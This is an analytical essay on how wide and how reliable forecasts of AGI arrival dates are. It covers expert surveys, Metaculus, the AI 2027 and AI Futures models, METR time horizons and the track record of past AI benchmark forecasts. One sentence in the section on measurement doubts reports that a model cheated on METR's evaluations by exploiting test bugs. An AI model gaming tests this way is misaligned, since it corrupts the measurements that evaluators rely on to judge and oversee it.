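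LEAP also surveys superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They gave the same 80% chance and a conditional median of 2047, or about a 40% overall chance by that year. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 74% by 2100, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The 2022 question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, so the comparison is loose. Still, the chance of AGI by mid-century roughly doubled in four years, while the chance of no AGI by 2100 hardly changed.

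### A 50% interval can look like confidence

Metaculus' list of questions shows two unlabeled dates in brackets after the median. The question's own page, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020), identifies them as quartiles, so the forecasters put a 25% chance on a date before late March 2028 and a 25% chance on a date after October 2036. Anyone who mistook this range for an 80% interval would think the forecasters far more confident than they are. A lognormal curve fitted to the median and quartiles, counting from the middle of 2026, gives an 80% interval from 2027 to about 2050. That interval spans about 23 years, compared with eight and a half for the published range.

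The middle half of the Metaculus forecast ends before the middle half of the LEAP forecast begins, even if we exclude the 20% chance of no AGI before 2100. Part of the gap may come from the definitions, though it isn't obvious which milestone should come first. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the Metaculus test too strict because it includes robotics, and too loose because an AI could pass it without being able to do most remote jobs. A reader who saw only one of these forecasts would still get a misleading idea of how settled the date is.

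The Metaculus range has also narrowed. In 2025 it ran from November 2027 to December 2041, with a median of July 2032. Since then the early end has moved by only four months, while the late end has moved more than five years earlier. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from forecasters dropping late dates. That is reasonable if they have learned that progress is fast, but a mistake if they have merely stopped considering what could cause a delay.

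### Individual forecasts with long tails

Kokotajlo is one of the best-known advocates of early dates, yet his distribution from early 2026 is wide. It peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that AI would reach the milestone by then. He put about 10% on AI reaching it within a year and another 10% on it taking more than 25 years. Ord divides the distribution by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later.

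The distribution is out of date as a forecast. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved about a year and a half earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the November figures are earlier still. Since August, however, the group has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. That assumption removes the late dates that regulation or a deliberate pause would cause, much as LEAP's condition removes the dates after 2100. The November forecasts should therefore be narrower than a forecast of what will actually happen.

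Ord's own range is the widest in the table, spanning almost a century. It hasn't changed much with the news. In August 2026, he told Wiblin that his median was still 2038 and that he couldn't rule out a timeline of nine months.

Earlier forecasters also gave wide ranges. Ord points out that all the leading estimates in a 2023 collection by the research group Epoch AI had 80% intervals at least 50 years wide. One of them came from a model based on the amount of computation behind intelligence in nature, and Epoch AI lists it with a 10th percentile of 2031, a median of 2052 and a 90th percentile after 2100.

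### What company leaders commit themselves to

In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said it would "almost certainly" arrive no later than 2030. He gave no probability for "almost certainly", but 95% would be a natural reading, which would leave only 5% for all later dates. A year later, Kokotajlo left about 50% for dates after 2030, for a milestone at least as demanding. Amodei's range is narrow compared with the others in the table.

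Amodei gave a numerical probability in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, putting the country of geniuses at 90% within ten years, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. That leaves a 10% chance of a date after early 2036, so the chance of a date after 2030 must be at least 10%. Either Amodei had become less confident over the year, or he had never meant more than 90% by "almost certainly". His later figure still implies an 80% interval no more than ten years wide, less than half the width of Kokotajlo's.

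Amodei's January 2026 essay gives another reason to doubt the earlier limit. He writes that if exponential progress continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats humans at essentially everything, but that continued progress "is not certain". Someone who is 95% sure of a date by 2030 leaves only a 5% chance for all possible delays, including a break in the trend. If Amodei thinks a break is more likely than that and would usually push the date past 2030, his own views imply that he was too confident in the limit.

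Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected over the previous three years, give or take a year or two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the preceding 18 months. These are good reasons to take the leaders' early dates seriously, but they provide less support for a firm latest date, because a trend that has held for three years can still break.

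Hassabis's window is harder to interpret. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that he expects AGI in two to three years, a narrower estimate than he had given before. If this is an 80% interval, it is only one year wide. It could equally be a rough median, which wouldn't show how wide his full range is.

### How a range becomes a single year

Press coverage of *AI 2027* shows how a wide forecast can reach the public as a narrow one. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028 and his co-authors' medians extended into the early 2030s. One co-author suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Eli Lifland, another co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

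Several news outlets nevertheless implied that the authors were confident about 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* names the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and objects that reporters exaggerated how far the forecast had moved by comparing the group's old most likely year with a new median. In Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, the most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030, so comparing the two would suggest a two-year delay even if his forecast hadn't changed.

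In October, after the error had been corrected, Voss (2026) repeated it in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, writing that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. The AI Futures Project's own record shows his median moving from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years rather than seven. By October, his median had moved earlier again.

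The authors are partly to blame. They put the year in the title and kept it after Kokotajlo's median had moved, partly because changing the scenario would have been annoying. The AI Futures Project also concedes that it hadn't displayed his old medians or the new most likely year very prominently. Kokotajlo's published distribution was wide, so the narrowness in this case came from the presentation and the reporting, not from his beliefs.

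Reporting on Amodei's January 2026 essay, Fortune (2026) wrote that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as" the next one to two years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) made him sound more certain by describing a "strong belief" that it would be here within a year or two, which turns the early end of a range into the expected date. The limit of 2030, however, came from Amodei himself.

Some forecasts give no date range. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and does not define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. An *AI 2027* author wrote on Astral Codex Ten that there was a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, meaning AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. That forecast gives a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. Lee's article is about whether such predictions can be scored,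 but it gives LEAP's median as 2050 without mentioning that this figure assumes AGI arrives before 2100.

### Who publishes a range at all

LEAP, Metaculus, Kokotajlo and Ord give ranges that span decades, while the ranges from company leaders and Benaich's report appear narrow. This difference partly reflects how the forecasts came about. LEAP and Metaculus ask every participant for a distribution or several points on one. Kokotajlo and Ord publish theirs voluntarily, and Ord chose his examples for an essay that recommends broad ranges. Someone who feels sure of a date has little reason to publish a distribution, so published intervals are probably wider than the beliefs of people in the field who never publish one.

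Selection also affects the dates themselves. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, and that company leaders have an incentive to promote their own work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of the volunteers who forecast AI progress for a survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The combined forecast of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 did not reach 50% until 2047. People who choose to forecast AI may therefore be more careful about uncertainty than their colleagues but still share a bias toward early dates, and a wide interval would make that bias harder to notice.

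## What uncertainty do quantitative timeline models leave out?

Some AGI forecasts come from computer models that calculate a range of dates, rather than from people's direct estimates. The width of that range depends on which uncertainties the modelers included, even though a calculated range can look more objective than a guess.

A quantitative timeline model starts with a formula for AI progress and ranges for its inputs. One input might be the time some measure of capability takes to double, with a range of 4 to 7 months. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the resulting arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of those dates gives the 80% interval. An input fixed at a single number adds nothing to the interval's width, even if the modelers are very unsure of that number.

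Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a model's inputs, assuming that its formula has the right form. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form itself. A simulation that uses only one formula leaves out structural uncertainty, and running it a million times instead of a thousand only makes the percentiles more precise under the same assumptions.

Timeline models can underestimate even parameter uncertainty if they draw each input independently. Suppose AI progress is the product of four equally uncertain growth rates. With independent draws, a high value for one rate often offsets a low value for another, so on a logarithmic scale the product is only twice as uncertain as a single rate. If a common cause pushes all four rates in the same direction, the product is four times as uncertain.

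### One trend, several formulas

Most of the recent timeline models start from time horizons, a measure published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 50% and 80% success, mostly on software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

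Growing from 40 hours at 50% success to 2,000 hours, or about one working year, would take the horizon 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the latest pace. A forecaster who requires 80% success has to start from a much shorter horizon. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success but only a little over one hour for 80%. A model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% might therefore have a horizon of only a few hours at 80%. If that horizon is 3.1 hours, reaching 2,000 hours would take 9.3 doublings.

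The doubling time is uncertain too. In January METR (2026) estimated it at about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023, or roughly 7 and 4 months. The formula might also be wrong, because later doublings could be faster or slower than the next one. If the next doubling takes T months, each later one takes r times as long as the one before, and n doublings remain, the wait is

t = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

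When r is 1, this becomes n × T.

| Assumption | Months from 40 hours to 2,000 | Months from 3.1 hours to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 23 | 37 |
| Every doubling takes 7 months | 40 | 65 |
| The next takes 4 months, each later one 10% less than the last | 18 | 25 |
| The next takes 4 months, each later one 10% more than the last | 28 | 57 |

Starting from 3.1 hours, increasing the doubling time from 4 to 7 months adds 28 months to the forecast. But even a forecaster who is certain that the next doubling will take 4 months faces a range of 25 to 57 months, because the form of the trend is uncertain. A simulation that varied only the doubling time, between 4 and 7 months, would never produce a wait as short as 25 months. The form of the trend matters most for distant milestones, because a 10% change per doubling has more doublings over which to build up. Starting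 from 40 hours, it matters less than the doubling time.

A trend that levels off can make a bigger difference. Suppose the horizon starts at 40 hours, doubles about every 4 months at first, and follows an S-shaped logistic curve toward a ceiling. With a ceiling of 4,000 hours, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after about 27 months. With a ceiling of 2,100 hours, it takes about 40 months, and with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, it never gets there. Yet at the start, these ceilings slow growth by only 1% to 4%, which is far too little to detect in the data.

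METR prefers a plain exponential because it fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because METR has seen no evidence of a slowdown. METR also warns that when a logistic curve is fitted to data from its early part, small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the trend, but it does not justify assigning a ceiling zero probability.

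### Doubts about the measure

Errors in the horizon itself have a fairly small effect on forecast dates, because the dates depend on the number of doublings needed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if each doubling takes four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

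The newest models are harder to measure because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, a range equivalent to about 15 months of progress. The estimate also depends on the curve that relates success to task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper, even though its performance had improved. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often by exploiting bugs in the tests that its measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated those attempts.

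A more serious problem is that equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A run of fast doublings may partly reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty rises slowly.

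Progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to other work either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmarks, with one of about 12 minutes for real work, based on OpenAI's internal data. Closing that 133-fold gap would take about seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each, and Naam argues that the horizon for real work is also growing more slowly. The ratio is rough because he reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a general capability index. But even a tenfold gap would add more than a year to a timeline, much more than errors in the human completion times would.

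### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known timeline model of the early 2020s shows what can happen when an important input has no range. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published it in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that she first estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, using several comparisons with biology. One was based on the human brain, and another on the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution, estimated at about 10⁴⁵ operations. Training GPT-3 took roughly 10²³. She then projected the growth of "effective compute", which combines spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms, and calculated when it would reach each requirement.

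Cotra's model, as listed in Epoch AI's collection, has a median of 2052 and an 80% interval from 2031 to after 2100. Most of its assumptions held up well. But Cotra's figures, like those in a later version by Tom Davidson, had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew about 10.7-fold. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% Cotra assumed.

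An error in a growth rate compounds. Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at 3.6-fold a year, but only about 12 years at 10.7-fold. The strangest biological comparisons made little difference because the high and low ones roughly canceled out. Critics discussed those comparisons at length, but Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part she had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for AGI. Even the study's rate is only about 1.7-fold a year, while the actual rate was roughly threefold.

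Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, called the model overconfident because it used single values for the efficiency of algorithms and the rate at which computation gets cheaper. He wanted distributions that could change over time. Using distributions would have added parameter uncertainty, and letting them change over time would have altered the model's structure.

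Changes of both kinds moved the median a long way. In 2023 Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer growth figures into Davidson's version, which moved it to 2030. The total shift was 23 years, slightly more than the 21 years between the original 10th percentile and median. The original range spanned about 70 years, but most of it fell after the median, so the original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. It needed an earlier median and a longer early tail, and extending the range later would not have helped.

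It is harder to tell whether better data would have changed Cotra's forecast at the time. A commenter under the Astral Codex Ten review suggested that social pressure might have led her to adjust other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. The review's author replied that she had few choices, because the study she used was the only suitable one available. The commenter then pointed out that Cotra listed about five changes when she later shortened her timeline, and none simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that she could have reached an earlier date in several reasonable ways, though it doesn't prove that she adjusted anything to fit. If modelers choose among such options partly by looking at the result, the model's range will partly reflect what people already believed.

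### The AI 2027 timelines model

The simulation behind *AI 2027* forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods extended the time-horizon trend. The forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each gave roughly 40% weight to constant doubling times and a similar weight to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

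The accelerating version is the formula above with r = 0.9. Each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds T / (1 − r). With the median starting value of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of its initial length or the length a superhuman coder requires. A computational physicist who examined the code in 2025 made this a central objection. A reader had tested the simulation by cutting the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median arrival date was still 2035.

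The choice of formula had a large effect compared with the range of inputs. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. The simulation started from a horizon of 15 minutes and used an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time. The table shows what those inputs imply without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Formula | Doubling time starts at 2.5 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
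|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 41 months | 73 months | 147 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 21 months | 37 months | 74 months |

The median wait with constant doublings is about the same as the 90th percentile with accelerating ones. Someone who trusted only the accelerating formula would therefore put the chance of waiting longer than the other formula's median at about 10%. Acceleration also makes disagreement about the target have less effect on the forecast date. Jurkovic set his threshold at only about six weeks of work, or 250 hours. If doublings take a constant 4.5 months, AI reaches his threshold 28 months before Lifland's, but if doublings accelerate, the gap is less than 8 months. Similar dates from the two forecasters would therefore be little evidence that they agreed on what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

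Giving weight to both formulas seems to include less structural uncertainty than it might appear, because every run of the model also had AI speeding up AI research. Progress therefore accelerated even in the version labeled exponential. The critic ran the speed-up formula backward and found that it put the pace of research in 2022 at about 0.6, compared with 1.1 at the start of the simulation. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The model also used a single fixed value for the 10% acceleration, although this was one of its most important numbers.

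The critic fitted two accelerating curves that matched METR's measurements about equally well, so past data could not determine which was right. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of only a few months. He also drew six plausible trends that reached the forecasters' thresholds anywhere from within a year to never.

Lifland and his colleagues preferred their second method, which relied less on the trend. It started from the date when AI would match the best human score on a set of machine-learning tasks, then added time for five remaining obstacles. They fitted a curve to past scores, which gave an 80% interval for that date of early 2026 to early 2027. The simulation instead used Lifland's own estimate, September 2025 to January 2031, which he said the curve had informed. His much wider range was probably wise, but a reader who saw only the fitted curve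 would have misunderstood where the simulation's uncertainty came from.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the critic a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several of them. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and challenged others to produce a better forecast. Lifland's revised version used a range for the rate of acceleration and moved the medians of both methods about two years later. The critic was more convincing about the formula, since the authors had given little reason for choosing that curve. But a formula can be poorly supported without its dates being too early, and most of the critic's six trends still reached at least one of the thresholds within about ten years.

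### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, then simulates the growth of effective compute, including AI's contribution to research.

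At first the group used METR's time horizon to set the requirement, and the model was sensitive to that choice. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Together with new data, these changes moved his median about a year and a half earlier. He lowered the required horizon because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is a reasonable judgment based on evidence rather than a measurement.

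*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges this method's weakness, saying it is unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. It adds two other ways to set the compute requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Each author then weighted the three methods.

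They preferred uplift and published a simple version of it. If the uplift is now U₀, an Automated Coder corresponds to U₁, and the quantity "uplift minus one" doubles every D months, the wait is

t = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates imply reaching the required uplift in 21 months, in May 2028. But evidence about current uplift varied widely. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4, but they may have exaggerated.

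| Current uplift | Months until uplift reaches 20 | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo's final 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Uncertainty about a single present-day number covers most of that range, even if the pace of growth, the required uplift and the formula are all correct. He treated 1.04 as a lower limit for that number, so he had reason to give April 2030 little weight. Still, his range leaves little room for the other uncertainties to push the date later.

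His co-authors used the same model and reached very different widths.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three users of the model assumed that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible, so differing views about regulation can't explain why their intervals range in width from about 3 years to 43. The difference must come from their inputs, weights and final adjustments. The intervals start within five months of each other but end up to 40 years apart, so the probability the model gives to a long delay depends heavily on its users' judgment.

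In the AI Futures Model, the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which its developers found somewhat encouraging. The agreement suggests that no one method is far out of line. However, each method only sets the compute requirement and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so all of them could be wrong together if the simulation of research progress is wrong. A METR researcher published another version early in 2026, but a METR progress report (2026) describes it as a simplified form of the AI Futures Model, so agreement between the two models would be weak support for either.

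The model faced a severe test within three months. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Still, the result suggested that the model's range was too narrow or its center too late, and the authors could not settle on an explanation.

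They then kept only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the predicted dates later. Filtering uses new evidence well when the formula is right and only the inputs are uncertain. If the formula is wrong, the surviving runs may be those whose unusual inputs happen to offset the error, and their predictions could become inaccurate as soon as they go beyond the period the evidence covers.

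### Can forecasters add the missing uncertainty?

One remedy is to run several models and give each a weight. In the time-horizon example, the wait from 3.1 hours was 25 months if doublings sped up, 37 if their pace stayed constant and 57 if they slowed down. Suppose those are the means of three distributions, each with a standard deviation of 8 months. By the variance rule from the first section, an equal mixture has a standard deviation of about 16 months, twice that of any one formula.

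But the weights are mostly a matter of judgment. Testing models on data they haven't seen can help. METR did this for the curves that relate success to task length, by fitting each curve without one group of tasks and then predicting the results for that group. Several curves did about equally well. Nobody can test a long-range trend this way on the 2030s, because the data don't exist yet. The choice of models is also arbitrary, because two versions of one idea get twice the weight if the forecaster counts them separately.

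Small changes in the weight given to each model can have large effects on the late end of a forecast's range. Suppose one model predicts that progress will level off before AGI, and the others predict that AGI will eventually arrive. If the plateau model gets a weight of 5%, the combined forecast has a 90th percentile, though it may be late. If it gets 15%, the probability of AGI never reaches 90%, so the 80% interval has no upper bound. A forecaster can't use past data that fit both kinds of trend to choose between 5% and 15%.

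Another remedy is to reserve some probability for the possibility that every model on the list is wrong. This protects against the problem in Cotra's forecast only if the reserve covers early dates as well as late ones. The reserve's size and distribution are arbitrary, but a forecaster who specifies them can revise them when evidence arrives. For example, someone might have given the AI Futures Model 90% in August and kept 10% for an unknown alternative in which a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had a 40% chance. If the speed-up was real, and the model had given it 4%, Bayes' rule would raise the alternative's share from 10% to about 53%. This calculation requires the 40% figure, so a forecaster who says only that "the model could be wrong" has no guidance on what to do after a surprise.

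*AI 2027* and its successors also publish a final judgment separately from the model's output. In 2025 this "all things considered" forecast adjusted for politics and the wider economy, with little explanation of how. Publishing both sets of numbers shows readers how far, and in which direction, a forecaster has moved from the model. The model's output still includes some opinion, since Kokotajlo's required time horizon was itself a judgment. The size of the final adjustment is also arbitrary, and a forecaster who has just seen a simulation's date may find it hard to move far from it.

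## When AI forecasts have come due, did the ranges hold?

Nobody can check forecasts of AGI's arrival yet, but forecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries, and many of those predictions have come due since 2022. In the largest set of 80% intervals, which covered outcomes at the end of 2025, about 77% contained the result. That is much closer to 80% than experiments on overprecision would suggest. In most of the other sets, AI progressed faster than the central forecast, sometimes reaching a level years earlier than predicted. So far, the record provides stronger evidence of bias than of overprecision.

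### Test scores in 2022 and 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting site Hypermind gave probability distributions for these scores as of June 30 of each of the next four years.

At the first deadline, two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best score on MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, was 50.3%, while they had expected 12.7%. The best score on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, was 67.5%, while they had expected 57.1%. Video recognition improved slightly faster than they expected, and work on making image classifiers hard to fool progressed slightly more slowly.

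The forecasts missed partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. The timing was also unlucky, because the MATH record jumped from about 7% to 50.3% on the day of the deadline. If the result had come out a day later, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about 2022. They would still have been far too pessimistic about 2023, when they expected 21% and the best score was 69.6%.

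Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored a second round of forecasts, made in the summer of 2022 for June 2023. His did well, with the MATH result at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's new distribution covered the MATH result but missed the MMLU result by a wide margin. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls Steinhardt and Metaculus the best calibrated, but two questions can't establish that, because a forecaster whose 80% intervals contained the truth only half the time would still capture both results a quarter of the time.

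### The 2022 tournament and the mathematics olympiad

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022, mainly to estimate threats to humanity. It also included shorter-range questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 that had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

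| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these probabilities are the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, they show where that result fell in the group's distribution. An 80% interval leaves out the top 10%, so the superforecasters' intervals would have contained only the QuALITY result. The experts' intervals would have contained every result except the olympiad gold, and three out of four is close to the expected 80%. But all eight probabilities are below one half, so both groups expected slower progress than occurred on every question.

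The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Expecting faster technological progress in general would have improved their AI forecasts but made these two worse.

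Across all 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which favored both rules, but assuming no change would have predicted AI scores poorly.

Steinhardt's forecast and the tournament experts' forecast differed almost only in width, which is rare. For the 2024 MATH score, his median was 80.7% and theirs was 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. Steinhardt thinks his range was wider because he had practiced calibration. A year later, Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed his 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed theirs. Judged by those forecasts, the experts' upper tail was too short, although the actual score was well below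 their 95th percentile.

### The 2025 survey came close to its stated confidence

The best evidence on whether the ranges held comes from a survey that AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, ran between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and 421 people answered at least some of them. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast, and between 111 and 149 people gave a valid one on each question. Epoch AI later compared the answers with the results at the end of 2025.

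| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
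| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 702 of the 906 intervals (77%) contained the result. Coverage was 81% on the five benchmarks and 65% on revenue and public concern. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the coverage for that question may be based on the lower figure. These forecasters did far better than the executives who predicted stock returns, whose coverage was 36%.

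However, the 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes, and one surprising result falls outside many people's intervals at once. Giving an interval was optional, and people who gave one may think more carefully about uncertainty. They were also forecasting only a year ahead and could see the current scores.

An accurate median can also mislead. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median afterward was about 10 points above it. The median of the two groups combined was within a point of the result. The best score had already passed the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 before that year began.

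Revenue was the largest miss, and part of it came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave the companies' annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a full year) as $4.7 billion, relying on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

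Cotra, who finished third in the survey, had a similar pattern of errors. She reports on Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath but underestimated revenue, predicting only about $17 billion. She points out that this reverses the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical use.

### Near-term forecasts have fallen behind in 2026

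LEAP's experts and superforecasters have a worse record on recent benchmarks than the AI Digest respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's late 2025 predictions for the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter points out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve five. Before that, the four best models had solved one each. Progress looks sudden on a test this small, but that was also a reason for forecasters to allow for large jumps.

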